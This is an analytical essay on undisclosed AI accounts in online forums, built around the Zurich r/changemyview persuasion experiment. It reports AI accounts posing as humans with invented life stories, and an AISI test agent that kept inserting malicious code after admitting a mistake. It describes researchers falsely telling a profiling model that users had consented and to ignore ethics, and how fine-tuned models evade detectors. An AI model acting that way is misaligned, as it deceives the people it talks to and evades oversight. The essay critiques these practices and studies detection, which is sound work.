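A probability of 0.3 is high for an ordinary thread. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of Reddit content is AI-generated, and most of that is presumably not planted support. At a probability of 0.05, an honest supporter's factor is 1.44 and the reader's confidence is 76%. The calculation also treats each account separately, but operators add accounts in batches. Exposing one plant should therefore make readers warier of other accounts on the same side in that thread.

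The result also depends on how reliable honest people are. Discovering the six plants lowers the reader's confidence from 69% to 40% if honest people are right 55% of the time, and from 97% to 16% if they are right 70% of the time. Planted accounts therefore mislead most in well-informed communities, where readers have the best reason to trust a headcount.

Undisclosed AI accounts can also make a group's votes less reliable. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem which, in its modern form, holds that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Fifteen such voters, each right 60% of the time, produce a correct majority about 79% of the time. If six accounts join and vote as a block for a side chosen without regard to the truth, the majority of the 21 is right only about 60% of the time, which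 is about as often as one of the original voters alone.

One objection is that human opinions were never independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another still share evidence, language and ways of thinking, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut and one person, Dawn, who judges it by its head movements. Both methods are 90% reliable and nobody misapplies them. If the methods give different answers for a chicken, the millions count for no more than Dawn. Similarly, if all 12 supporters had relied on one article and all 8 opponents on another that was equally reliable, the reader should have been 50% confident, not 84%.

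The objection is correct about the 84%, but it doesn't make planted accounts equivalent to people. Barnett discusses Lackey's point that someone who copies an answer may first have checked it or judged its source reliable, so the copy carries some weight. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, likewise denies that opinions which aren't independent are always worthless. A copied opinion carries weight because the person might have rejected it, whereas an operator's accounts would have backed the claim whatever they had read. People also often link to the article they are relying on, so readers can see that they share a source, which an operator hides.

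This argument applies only weakly to the Zurich experiment. Direct replies on r/changemyview have to disagree with the post, so readers can't tell who is right by counting them, and the researchers didn't have their accounts support one another. The argument applies much more strongly to product recommendations, comments to regulators and any thread where people may take either side.

### Invented experience as evidence

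When people tell stories about their lives, something similar has usually happened to them. But a language model can produce such a story whether or not anything like it happened, so its story is not evidence that it did. A reader who believes a person wrote the story will treat it as evidence anyway, and may form a false belief even after reasoning carefully.

An invented personal story matters most when it supports a general claim. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* describes a Zurich account that posed as a domestic violence counsellor and claimed that the most vulnerable women are those "sheltered by overprotective parents". This would be worth knowing if a real counsellor had noticed it over years of work, but from an invented one it is a guess, and a reader who believes it could overlook someone in danger. Jaidka and Ahmed reprint a comment whose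 supposed author works in tech and has met construction workers who understand social issues better than most political analysts. The comment used these nonexistent workers to argue against a view it called "intellectual aristocracy".

Undisclosed AI accounts can make the existing problem of invented personal stories much worse. People made up stories on forums long before language models, and a sensible reader already gives an anonymous anecdote little weight. But a human liar has to think of each story and keep it consistent, and most people don't bother. The Zurich accounts claimed a personal identity in more than two-fifths of their comments. If such accounts became common, readers would have to discount every story more heavily, and the people who lost most would be those with real experience and no other way to prove it, such as victims of abuse.

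An operator who wants to persuade has no reason to post a typical story. This weakens the subtler defence that a model's invented counsellor may resemble actual counsellors because the model learns from what real people have written. It may sometimes resemble them, but if a tournament like the one in the Zurich software selects stories for how well they persuade, the selected stories will be unrepresentative even if the model's first drafts are representative.

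### An exchange that only one side can lose

Deliberation is also supposed to be reciprocal. Someone who offers reasons accepts that the other person may have better ones, and can be asked to answer for what they said. An AI account can't take part on these terms, because its operator sets its aim and a good reply doesn't change that aim. Its persona also has no reputation elsewhere that a shameful comment could damage. The person replying gives time, thought and sometimes painful personal details, and receives only an imitation of these in return.

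Alpert and Adams argue that people can ask another human what they want, assess their motives and decide whether to trust them, but have no such way to find out why a program is producing a particular argument.

The Zurich accounts rarely continued a discussion after their first comment. The archive has only 17 more comments than discussions, so a user who replied with a question or a counterexample almost never got an answer.

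A fair objection is that many humans aren't open to persuasion either. r/changemyview asks the original poster to be open to it but doesn't ask this of challengers, who may be playing devil's advocate and may never return. Lobbyists don't change sides when someone on a forum makes a good argument. Language models, by contrast, are gracious in argument, and nearly three-quarters of the Zurich comments contained some agreement or concession.

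A concession matters only if it has consequences. A person who admits a point in one thread may remember it in the next, while an AI account whose instructions haven't changed will start again from the same position. The agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test kept trying to add its malicious code after admitting a mistake. People who know that someone is a lobbyist can decide how much effort to spend on them, but users who don't know they are talking to an AI can't make that decision.

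The argument is strongest against an operator who sets an account's aim and then leaves it to run on its own, and it weakens as the operator becomes more involved. Someone who has a model write up their own opinion, reads the replies and sometimes concedes a point is taking part in a real exchange, even if the wording isn't theirs.

### Whether the reasons are all that matters

One objection is that an argument is as good as its reasons, whoever makes it, so readers should judge a comment by its content and not its source.

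That is right for arguments the reader can check, such as a mathematical proof or a comment that points out a contradiction in someone's position. Some evidence also suggests that people respond to AI this way. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, researchers asked participants to explain their reactions in their own words. The 584 people whose belief had fallen and whose answers the researchers could classify mostly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. But the 474 who had not been persuaded cited a lack of trustworthiness and objectivity, along with insufficient evidence. People don't always know what changed their minds, however, so these explanations may not be accurate.

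Readers may also leave checkable claims unchecked. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, supplying many facts made models more persuasive even as the facts became less accurate. Someone who reads a 226-word comment with five statistics will probably look up one at most and trust the rest. How much trust is reasonable depends on who wrote the comment and why.

The reply fails completely for testimony, which relies on a particular person having had an experience, and for headcounts, which rely on separate people agreeing. It also fails for agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions and considerations a group discusses. Suppose a policy has ten good arguments for it and ten against, and an operator's accounts keep raising only the ten in favour. Each argument holds up when checked, but the group still gets a lopsided picture. A courtroom lawyer also argues one side, but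 jurors know whom the lawyer works for and hear from the other side.

Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, show how easily the choice of personas can shift a discussion. They had AI personas reply to real Reddit posts in a simulation, then increased the share of female personas. In the technology threads, this raised the share of topics with no counterpart in the comparison discussions from 43.8% to 53.3%. The new topics included job loss, caregiving and the hidden work of maintaining systems. They may well have improved the discussion, and because only AI personas were replying, the simulation doesn't show what people would have done. But the operator changed which topics came up without any account having to make a false statement or a bad argument.

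### Better arguments and less hostility

Some researchers think AI participants could improve discussions. If they are right, the important question is whether the improvement depends on hiding that the participants are AI.

Chakraborty and colleagues studied the effect of AI participants on 221 students, who discussed a harmless subject in nine online threads over four days. Some threads had only human members, while others also had generic AI agents or agents with personas. The students couldn't reliably tell which threads had AI in them. Among students who posted in the human-only threads, 63% received no reply, compared with 27% in threads with generic agents and 21% in threads with persona agents. The students' own posts also covered a wider range of topics in the threads with AI, where their average similarity was about 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the human-only threads.

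These benefits are smaller than they look. The agents replied to about 70% of students, so their own replies largely explain the fall in unanswered posts. Students replied to one another less often with generic agents than without AI (0.35 replies each, compared with 0.48). With persona agents, they did so about as often as without AI. In all three conditions, 55–58% of students posted a second time. A wider range of subjects doesn't necessarily make a discussion better, and with only nine threads, one lively group could affect an average.

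The experiment suggests that AI agents don't need invented lives to improve a discussion. The persona agents used words such as "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments, often to share experiences, while the generic agents did so in only 7% and mostly asked questions. The generic agents broadened the students' posts just as much, and their threads were the only ones where students felt more heard than in the human-only threads (5.1 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale). An agent that asks questions has little need to pass for a person, though the experiment did not test this with labelled agents.

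*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* reports two more direct tests, experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 participants in which the program ArgumentBot joined group chats about healthcare as "Alex". After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the chat with a list of arguments drawn from the answers of 66 experts and raised one that was missing. In the second experiment, groups without the bot mentioned an average of 15.4 distinct arguments, compared with 16.6 in groups with "Alex (AI Moderator)" and 17.4 in groups with "Alex (Moderator)". The number of arguments each participant made did not differ to a statistically significant degree between those two names.

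The bot was least effective when disguised as an ordinary participant. Under the bare name "Alex", it increased the number of arguments each person made in the first experiment but not in the second. Presenting the bot as a moderator seems to have mattered more than hiding that it was an AI. In the second experiment, whatever name the bot used, participants felt they had less opportunity to take part than people in groups without it. In most conditions, they also rated the discussion as less representative of different views, although it contained more arguments.

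The evidence on hostility is weaker. In the simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues, AI comments scored about 0.03 on an automated measure of toxicity, while human comments on the same posts scored 0.108. But the AI comments were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.541 for generic agents and 0.458 for personas, against 0.225 for people. Adding polite comments lowers a thread's average hostility without making any person in it less hostile, and if those comments make similar points, the thread may also become duller.

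Concealment might help an AI change hostile people's behaviour, but that is a poor reason to hide it. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots that talked with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments and encouraged them to be more civil. Some users reflected on what they had written, but others found the bot condescending, and several disliked being told how to behave by a bot. They might have accepted the same advice from someone they took for a person, but hiding the AI would disregard their clear objection to such advice from a machine. Any gain in civility would also be at risk if somebody discovered the truth.

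Disclosure leads some users to dismiss an AI account. When the declared AI fact-checking account described in *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* commented on YouTube videos, one user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. Other users liked its comments, agreed with them or argued back, so a disclosed AI can still take part in a discussion with people who are willing to engage with it.

### Trust among the people who remain

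Undisclosed AI participants can harm a community even if everything they post is accurate and polite. The argument runs:

1. People who learn that AI accounts have posed as humans start to suspect other accounts.
2. They can't tell well enough who is human, so much of the suspicion falls on people.
3. People under suspicion get less of a hearing, and some of them leave or stop posting.
4. A forum can't deliberate well without them.

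People can't protect themselves from a risk they don't know about, but more suspicion protects them only if it falls on the right accounts. A commenter at Retraction Watch argued that any trust r/changemyview's users had that everyone there was human was "deceptive and misplaced to begin with", and that the experiment did them a favour by breaking it. But if readers suspect humans and AI accounts about equally, honest supporters lose part of their weight, as worked out above, and readers learn nothing about which accounts to ignore.

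There is fairly good evidence that people suspect humans of being AI. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that people in small groups with hidden AI members judged 27.6% of their human teammates and 31.7% of their AI teammates to be AI. In the student experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 61% of the people in human-only threads thought that someone in the discussion was an AI, almost the same share as in threads that contained one. The questionnaire may have suggested the idea to some participants, but reading about a secret experiment suggests it to forum users too.

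Suspicion also seems to reduce trust in the person suspected. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, describes an email experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues in which people trusted their correspondent less when they suspected AI was helping to write the messages. A stilted message could have caused both the suspicion and the distrust, so the finding doesn't prove that one led to the other. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites work on a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written text less when they believe they are looking at a mixture of AI and human writing, which is what a forum with undisclosed AI participants contains.

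It is much less clear how often suspicion drives people away. The most detailed account comes from Gilbert, a researcher who also moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where people with expertise answer questions about history. She reports that users increasingly accuse one another of being AI or using it. The forum does have AI-run bots, but the accused are often real experts, and one was a famous historian who had contributed for years. According to Gilbert, accusations fall disproportionately on people with disabilities and people learning English, especially in former Commonwealth countries. The moderators remove all public accusations, but they sometimes mistake a real person for AI and ban them. Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the forum after a false accusation.

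She is well placed to notice this, because moderators see the accusations they delete. But she gives no counts, and she is asking for more support for moderators, which gives her some reason to emphasise the problem. AskHistorians also requires long, careful answers in formal prose, which readers may be especially likely to mistake for AI, so a forum full of jokes and fragments might have fewer false accusations.

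Interviews with other communities suggest the same. For *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), researchers interviewed contributors to question-and-answer communities and found that those who suspected automation either disengaged or asked for stricter moderation. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that helps people write supportive comments in mental health forums. One person who tried it predicted that if others knew the tool existed, they would doubt whether any comment came from a person. Another feared that people asking for help would think nobody had read their posts. The researchers call this predicted effect "authorship spillover", and nobody has yet measured it in a forum.

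Surveys show that many people are worried, but they don't show what people do about it. Gilbert cites Pew Research Center findings that nearly three-quarters of Americans thought it was important to be able to tell AI content from human content, and more than half were not confident that they could.

Schroeder and colleagues predict that distrust will push people out of open forums and into private groups. They say this is already happening and see advantages in it, because small groups can have better norms and more context. But people in private groups hear less from those who disagree with them, and outsiders can't see how the groups are moderated. A commenter at Retraction Watch belongs to a close-knit Reddit group about one faction in a 15-year-old video game, and he is sure its members are human because he knows many of them well. Groups like his will probably be fine. Large forums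 where strangers argue are most at risk, and those are the forums that expose people to views they wouldn't otherwise encounter.

The Zurich experiment should be the best test of these effects, because hundreds of AI comments came to light on a known date in a forum with public records. But the reactions described here come from a few people who cared enough to speak up within days of the news. Gilbert asked whether people in the forum would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. A commenter at Retraction Watch said that if AI accounts became prevalent he would become "unpersuadable" online. The moderator Logan MacGregor told Ho that the experiment had left him feeling violated, although he thought the researchers meant well and was glad of the attention it brought to the problem.

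Nobody appears to have published a study of what r/changemyview's users did after the moderators announced the experiment on 26 April 2025. Researchers could compare the number of posts, the share of comments that earned a delta and the number of accusations of AI use before and after that date. They would need to compare the results with similar forums, since AI-written text was spreading on other forums too. They would still have trouble counting people who had only read the forum and then stopped, and a survey of current users would miss everyone who had left.

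## How well people and software detect AI participants

Someone looking for an AI participant can examine a text, an account or a group of accounts, and each provides different evidence.

Language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do and to vary their writing less. Detection software that has only the text to work with therefore usually measures how predictable a passage is or compares it with known samples of human and AI writing. Each word adds a little evidence and a lot of noise. As a rough model, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of words and the noise only with its square root, so a 500-word essay gives a signal about five times as clear as a 20-word reply. Short forum posts are the hardest case, both for this reason and because people write them in slang and fragments that differ between communities.

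Other users can check an account's history, including when it joined, how often it posts and whether it answers questions. The platform can also see which internet connections it uses. Comparing accounts can reveal odd similarities, such as links to the same websites or replies that arrive within seconds of each other, even when each account looks ordinary on its own.

### Readers choosing between two conversations

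*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers could pick out a human conversation when they knew the other was AI-generated. The human conversations were comments on 14 Reddit posts from December 2023 about everyday subjects such as food and health. To create the AI versions, a language model (GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 70B) replaced every comment with one of about the same length, keeping the order of replies. The 203 participants saw up to six pairs of conversations side by side and chose the human one in each.

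They chose wrongly in 39% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 66% of the time with GPT-4o but only 56% with Llama 3. Longer conversations did not reliably help. Accuracy peaked at eight comments and fell close to chance at 16, perhaps because people lost concentration. Only the eight-comment result differed significantly from the single-comment result.

Bouleimen and colleagues point out that 39% exceeds the 30% error rate traditionally associated with passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The comparison is loose because these readers, unlike Turing's judge, could not ask questions. Ordinary forum readers are at a greater disadvantage, since nobody has told them that an AI is present or given them a human version to compare. The models in the experiment had no personas and only simple instructions, and companies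 have since released much stronger models.

Afterwards, participants described what had helped them. The researchers analysed the answers of the 58 who had been right at least 80% of the time, and 82.5% of those answers mentioned style. The paper is inconsistent about the most common cue, which appeared in 49.1% of answers. In a table it is formal or overly polished wording, but in the text it is tone, meaning a lack of sarcasm or humour. The table is probably right, because the paper's discussion also stresses formality. Other answers mentioned a lack of typos and slang, or AI commenters who agreed with each other too much.

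These 58 people may not have been especially good judges. If all 203 had the same 61% chance of being right each time, about 51 would get at least five out of six right by luck. Their answers show what people look for but are weak evidence of what works for detecting AI.

At least one of the cues participants reported was probably wrong. In 14% of the answers, participants said the AI comments were longer, although the models were instructed to match the human word counts. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that the AI comments felt longer because they had less content in the same number of words. Another cue, the absence of genuine personal opinions, would have misled people on r/changemyview, where the Zurich accounts often posted invented life stories.

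### People in a live chat

The groups of three that Yan and colleagues studied were more like an ordinary forum, because nobody had told the participants to expect an AI. Afterwards, each participant classed both teammates as human, AI or "not sure". They recognised 30.8% of the AI teammates, barely more than the 27.6% of human teammates they wrongly classed as AI. The first figure is 31.7% in the related paper quoted earlier. Judging by the share of "not sure" answers, they took about half of the AI teammates for people. Neither the task nor the mix of humans and AIs made a detectable difference.

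An accusation from one of these participants would be almost worthless as evidence. If one member in ten is an AI, someone they accuse has an 11% chance of being one, barely higher than the 10% chance for a member picked at random.

The chats contained usable clues. Both the supportive and the contrarian AIs wrote longer messages than people did. The supportive ones were also unusually positive, and the contrarian ones used more negative and moralising language. Participants either didn't notice these differences or attributed them to personality, which was reasonable after ten minutes with a stranger. Yan and colleagues cite work by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman in which people treated first-person pronouns and informal language as signs of a human author, although neither is reliable.

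Schoolchildren did much better in a game that encouraged them to ask questions. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school students at a summer camp chatted under code names in teams of three with three AI "doppelgängers", each running on GPT-4o mini and imitating one of the students. After every 100 seconds of chat, the students voted on whom to remove. On the first day, 79.3% of votes correctly named an AI. This rose to 86.7% on the second day, even though the AIs had by then received more information about the students and sounded more like them.

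These scores aren't directly comparable with the adults'. In the first round, three of a student's five fellow players were AIs, so a random vote would be right 60% of the time. Each student could also tell that any player claiming to be them was an AI. The improvement between the two days was not statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.10), but it was in a second analysis that accounted for differences between players and the stage of the game.

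The students also changed how they played. Messages that relied on something the AIs couldn't know rose from 3.0% to 15.4% of the total, and messages coordinating votes rose from 12.6% to 24.4%. Irrelevant chatter fell from 37.7% to 9.0%. One student asked what colour the wall was, and another asked for a player's full last name. When a student asked how many people were in the chat, an AI answered six, although only three of the six players were human.

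Wording was much less helpful for detecting the AIs. They used slang such as "no cap" that students hadn't taught them, and one copied a child's habit of adding extra n's to "Lebron". One student stopped using slang because seeing the AI use it was so unsettling.

Schumacher and colleagues attribute the better votes to the new questions. That is plausible, but the evidence is mainly that the votes and the questions changed between the same two days. Two researchers who read the full transcripts without a time limit correctly identified about 92% of the AIs on both days, which suggests that the AIs hadn't become easier to spot on the second day.

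Most forum users can't use this strategy. They don't share a room, they rarely know one another's names, and a stranger who refuses to answer a personal question may just value privacy. Members of a group with a shared history have more to ask about, but they can still be fooled. Schumacher and colleagues cite a system built to imitate particular people, which close friends and family failed to identify 44% of the time.

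### Software that reads the text

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested detectors on AI-generated social media posts. They took the position of a reasonably sophisticated operator and generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics, using open models, commercial models and fine-tuned models (those trained further on selected examples). The detectors could identify the posts when the people running the detectors knew which model wrote the text and had access to it, as researchers usually assume. Detection was much worse when the posts came from a fine-tuned model that its owner had kept private.

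The second situation is more realistic. Kilcher's bots on 4chan, Weiss's comments to Idaho and one of the three conditions in the Zurich experiment all used fine-tuned models. A detector's score on text from well-known chatbots is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform against operators who fine-tune their models. Dawkins and colleagues argue that the problem affects every field that relies on detection, because people also fine-tune models for ordinary, legitimate uses.

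A detector could compensate for short posts by analyzing everything an account has written. The surviving Zurich accounts posted an average of more than 100 comments each, with a median length of 226 words, so a typical account produced as much text as a short book. But pooling comments doesn't help if the detector consistently misjudges a writer, for example because they always write formal, careful English.

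### Timing and coordination

Methods based on behaviour avoid some of these problems but have others. Li classed Moltbook accounts that posted regularly as autonomous and those that posted irregularly as human-influenced, but about 30% fell in between.

The four accounts that produced nearly a third of Moltbook's comments posted them close together in time, which suggested a single controller, but their wording did not. Li expected a single operator's output to be repetitive and measured how similar each account's comments were to one another. The average similarity was 0.157, lower than the 0.258 for ordinary accounts. A filter for repetitive text would therefore have missed the suspicious accounts and might have flagged ordinary ones instead.

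Li still concludes that the four accounts probably belonged to one bot farm. The timing seems to be better evidence than the similarity score, which only measures whether each account repeated itself, not whether the four resembled one another. But nobody has confirmed who ran the accounts, so the case can't show how often the timing method is right.

Shared behaviour has also exposed larger networks, such as the Twitter botnet that Yang and Menczer traced through its repeated links. An account that works alone, or never appears in the same thread as its operator's other accounts, leaves much less of this evidence.

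### What Reddit's filters caught

The Zurich experiment was an unannounced test of both people and software on a live forum. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' draft paper, states that the forum's users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, and presents this as confirmation that people have trouble recognising AI-generated text.

At least one user was suspicious, however. In Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, Logan MacGregor recalls that before he became a moderator, he took an interest in one of the accounts, which was active in some of the same threads. He thought it belonged to a foreign government's misinformation campaign, but its comments didn't fit that explanation. He says he "clearly identified" it as a bot but didn't report it, and that he later felt bad about this.

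This is one person's memory, described after he learned the truth, which may have made his earlier suspicion seem firmer than it was. But it shows why a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody noticed. The researchers could count only the suspicions that someone expressed, and the forum forbids commenters to accuse one another of bad faith. A user who suspects an account may also just stop replying.

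Reddit's software did better than its users at detecting the AI accounts. According to the researchers, as reported by 404 Media, automated spam filters "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, which means that Reddit hid their comments from everyone else, usually without telling the account holder. The CMV Mod Team instead says that Reddit's administrators removed these accounts for violating the terms of service.

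Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company didn't know about the experiment until afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. But Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes him as saying Reddit had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts". Both statements can be true if the filters treated the accounts as ordinary spam and nobody at Reddit connected them. Alpert and Adams ask why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain before banning the accounts if it had detected them during the study. Most likely, it had already hidden the ones it detected and had missed the rest.

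Reddit hasn't said what the filters reacted to. The wording of the comments is an unlikely explanation, because the same set of models wrote for all the accounts, and 13 of those accounts went on posting for months. The timing suggests that the filters reacted to how the accounts behaved. Ho reported that Reddit hid the other 21 within the first two weeks, when they were new and had little history. New accounts that immediately post long replies on divisive subjects, perhaps from a shared internet connection, resemble a spam operation whether a person or a model writes the text. This is an inference from the outcome, though, and chance or reports from users could also explain why some accounts weren't hidden.

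Reddit's filters caught 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts (62%), though they may not have been looking for AI at all. That figure doesn't show how often the filters hide genuine newcomers, a rate only Reddit could work out. If they hide a large share of them too, they caught the Zurich accounts mainly by being strict with everyone new.

### Why most flags can be wrong

As in surveys, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong when AI accounts are rare. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, of which 1% are AI, and a detector catches 95% of AI accounts and wrongly flags 2% of humans. It flags 95 of the 100 AI accounts and 198 of the 9,900 humans, so only about a third of the 293 flagged accounts are AI.

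If a detector catches a share *s* of AI accounts and wrongly flags a share *f* of human accounts, the share of the detector's flags that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of all accounts that are AI. The table applies this formula to the same detector on forums of 100,000 accounts.

| Share of accounts that are AI | AI accounts flagged | Humans flagged | Share of flags that are right |
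|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 1,900 | 71% |
| 20% | 19,000 | 1,600 | 92% |

The number of wrongly flagged people hardly changes between the first three rows. What changes is how many AI accounts there are to find.

r/changemyview would have been near the top of the table. MacGregor told Community Signal that the forum gets tens of thousands of comments a day, while the Zurich accounts posted about 14. If a detector with the same error rates had checked 20,000 comments a day, it would have found 13 of the 14 and flagged about 400 comments by people. Some of those 400 might have turned out to be other operators' AI comments, so the true picture would have been a little better. But the moderators were already struggling with their queue of reports, which is partly why they had recruited MacGregor.

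A lower false-positive rate helps more than catching the last few AI accounts. For 90% of flags to be right when 1% of accounts are AI, the detector above could wrongly flag no more than about one person in 940. To be reasonably sure it is this accurate, its developers would need to test it on about 2,800 known humans, even if it wrongly flagged none of them. Prolific's check for AI agents in surveys made no mistakes in its test, but that test included only 124 people.

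Another remedy is to treat a flag as a reason to look further. If a second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 96% of the accounts flagged by both will be AI, and the two checks together will still catch 90% of AI accounts. Independence is difficult to achieve because two detectors that both analyse the text will tend to wrongly flag the same careful writers, so the second adds little. A check on wording and a check on posting behaviour are more likely to wrongly flag different people.

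### People mistaken for bots

A case from before modern chatbots shows how a second check that merely repeats the first can reproduce its mistakes. Global Voices' *In the Fight Against Pro-Kremlin Bots, Tech Companies Are Suspending Regular Users* (2018) examined 106 Twitter accounts whose usernames matched names on a list of "suspicious" accounts from Reddit. Twitter had restricted nearly all of them. Some seemed to belong to real people with no obvious ties to Russia, including a marketer in Brazil. An inactive account called LGBTUnited shared its name with a troll farm's page but apparently had no other connection to it. After Reddit blocked a user known as ajcrwl, the block seemed to carry over to Twitter.

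Global Voices inferred the cause of the restrictions from their pattern, and some of the accounts looked fake or posted spam. But if Twitter was relying on usernames, its restrictions were no evidence that Reddit had been right, even though anyone who saw both would have thought that two companies had reached the same conclusion.

The wrongful bans on AskHistorians that Gilbert describes had a different cause, since moderators there were judging how people write. Better software wouldn't necessarily spare the people she worries about. If a detector with a 2% false-positive rate treats formal or unusual English as a sign of AI, its errors will fall mostly on a few groups, such as people who learned English at school, whose own rate could be many times higher. The average doesn't show this, so developers should report the rate separately for the groups most at risk.

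Mistakes are harder to correct when the restriction is hidden. Users can appeal an open ban, and r/changemyview also lets them appeal removed comments. A shadowbanned user may keep writing posts that nobody else can see for weeks, and may conclude that the community isn't interested in them.

### Evidence that is harder to fake

Operators adapt once they learn what gives their accounts away, as Kilcher did when he adjusted his bots and sent them back to 4chan. Any published accuracy figure therefore applies to the accounts that existed at the time of the test. Wording is usually the easiest thing for an operator to change, so it is the least durable evidence.

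Behaviour is harder to disguise. An account that stays in a community for months has to keep its life story consistent and respond sensibly to events and questions. Accounts in a campaign share a goal, so they tend to favour the same brand or candidate even when their wording differs. Behaviour can also mislead, as it did when Reddit users posted mushroom emojis by hand, and vendors sell comments from old accounts with real histories. But buying or building a history takes money or time, which limits how many accounts an operator can run.

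Provenance records, which show where a text or account came from, are even better when they are available. OpenAI could link six posts on X to a single request because it held the text its model had produced. A platform's login records can connect accounts that never interact. Such records are hard for operators to falsify because someone else keeps them, but a company has no record of what a downloaded model writes on a private machine.

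Volunteer moderators, who do most of the checking, rarely have access to this evidence. They can see an account's posts and public history but not its login records or an AI company's logs. They could handle suspicious accounts more fairly if platforms told them why a filter had flagged an account and how often such flags are wrong.

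## Research on people who do not know they are dealing with an AI

Researchers who run AI accounts in a forum know which accounts those are, so they can tell the other participants at any time. Research ethics has long-standing rules about when they must do so, and much of the argument over the r/changemyview experiment is about whether the Zurich team had a good enough reason to break those rules.

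### Consent and its exceptions

Informed consent means agreeing to take part in a study after learning what it involves and what the risks are. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that researchers have come to treat it as fundamental "because it underpins respect for persons and supports individual autonomy".

Ethics committees allow some deception, since people may behave differently if they know what a researcher is looking for. Usually the participants still know that they are in a study. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people consented to take part and then talked to an AI assistant that had a hidden incentive. The researchers revealed the incentive afterwards in a debriefing, where participants learn what happened in a study and why. Some ethicists are stricter. In the University of Lucerne's *University of Zurich Provokes With AI Posts*, Peter Kirchschlaeger calls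 for informing people "comprehensively and clearly in advance", which would seem to rule out even this design.

Studying people who don't know they are research subjects at all needs a stronger justification. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst lists what she would check in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*:

1. The study exposes people only to the sort of risk they face in daily life.
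2. No other scientific method can answer the question.
3. The likely gain in knowledge is worth going without consent.
4. The researchers inform people as soon as possible, explain why they didn't ask, and let them withdraw their data.

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) summarises similar conditions in US federal rules. The risk must be minimal, the lack of consent must not harm people's rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable if consent were required, and people should get further information afterwards where appropriate.

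### What binds a social scientist

The force of these principles depends on where the researcher works. In the United States, the Common Rule governs research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it more widely. An institutional review board must generally approve a covered study before it starts, and can stop a study that departs from the approved plan. The rule exempts some harmless behavioural experiments, but an experiment that deceives participants is exempt only if they agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them.

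Switzerland also has a law with binding approvals, the Human Research Act, but it covers research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. An experiment on political argument normally falls outside it, so only the university's own committee reviews it. A University of Zurich spokesperson told 404 Media that its committee's assessments of social science are "recommendations that are not legally binding".

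The European Union has no general law that requires ethics approval for social science. Member states and universities set their own rules, and the EU requires ethics checks for research it funds. EU data protection law does restrict researchers' use of data about ethnic origin and political opinions, with some exceptions for research, and it can apply to researchers outside the EU who monitor people in it. Swiss data protection law applies too. The personalised condition on r/changemyview depended on guesses about ethnic origin and political opinions, so data protection law may have been the only binding law that directly concerned the study's methods.

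### How the study got past its reviewers

In April 2024 the Ethics Committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debates about values. One of its four studies used AI chatbots in online forums, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

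The Zurich researchers could not run this study and also follow the committee's last piece of advice, to comply fully with the community's rules, because r/changemyview banned undisclosed AI comments. A committee with binding powers would have had to refuse the study or require the moderators' permission. The Zurich committee's advice was not binding, so it could leave the researchers to resolve the contradiction. They went ahead with an approval number, which they later quoted to the moderators.

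The researchers also changed their plan after the review. The CMV Mod Team reports that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without first consulting it. Personalisation meant compiling a profile of each poster, a separate risk that a committee would want to weigh. The researchers had mentioned a provision for group applications, which let them apply before they had fully defined each study. The moderators thought this provision invited abuse. It at least makes a change of plan easy to miss, because the committee has less detail to compare with the final study.

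The researchers falsely told the profiling model that users had consented, and instructed it not to "worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns", probably because it might otherwise have refused. Jaidka and Ahmed write that the accounts were instructed not to prioritise ethics in their persuasive exchanges, but the quoted instruction comes from the prompt for profiling users, not the one for writing comments.

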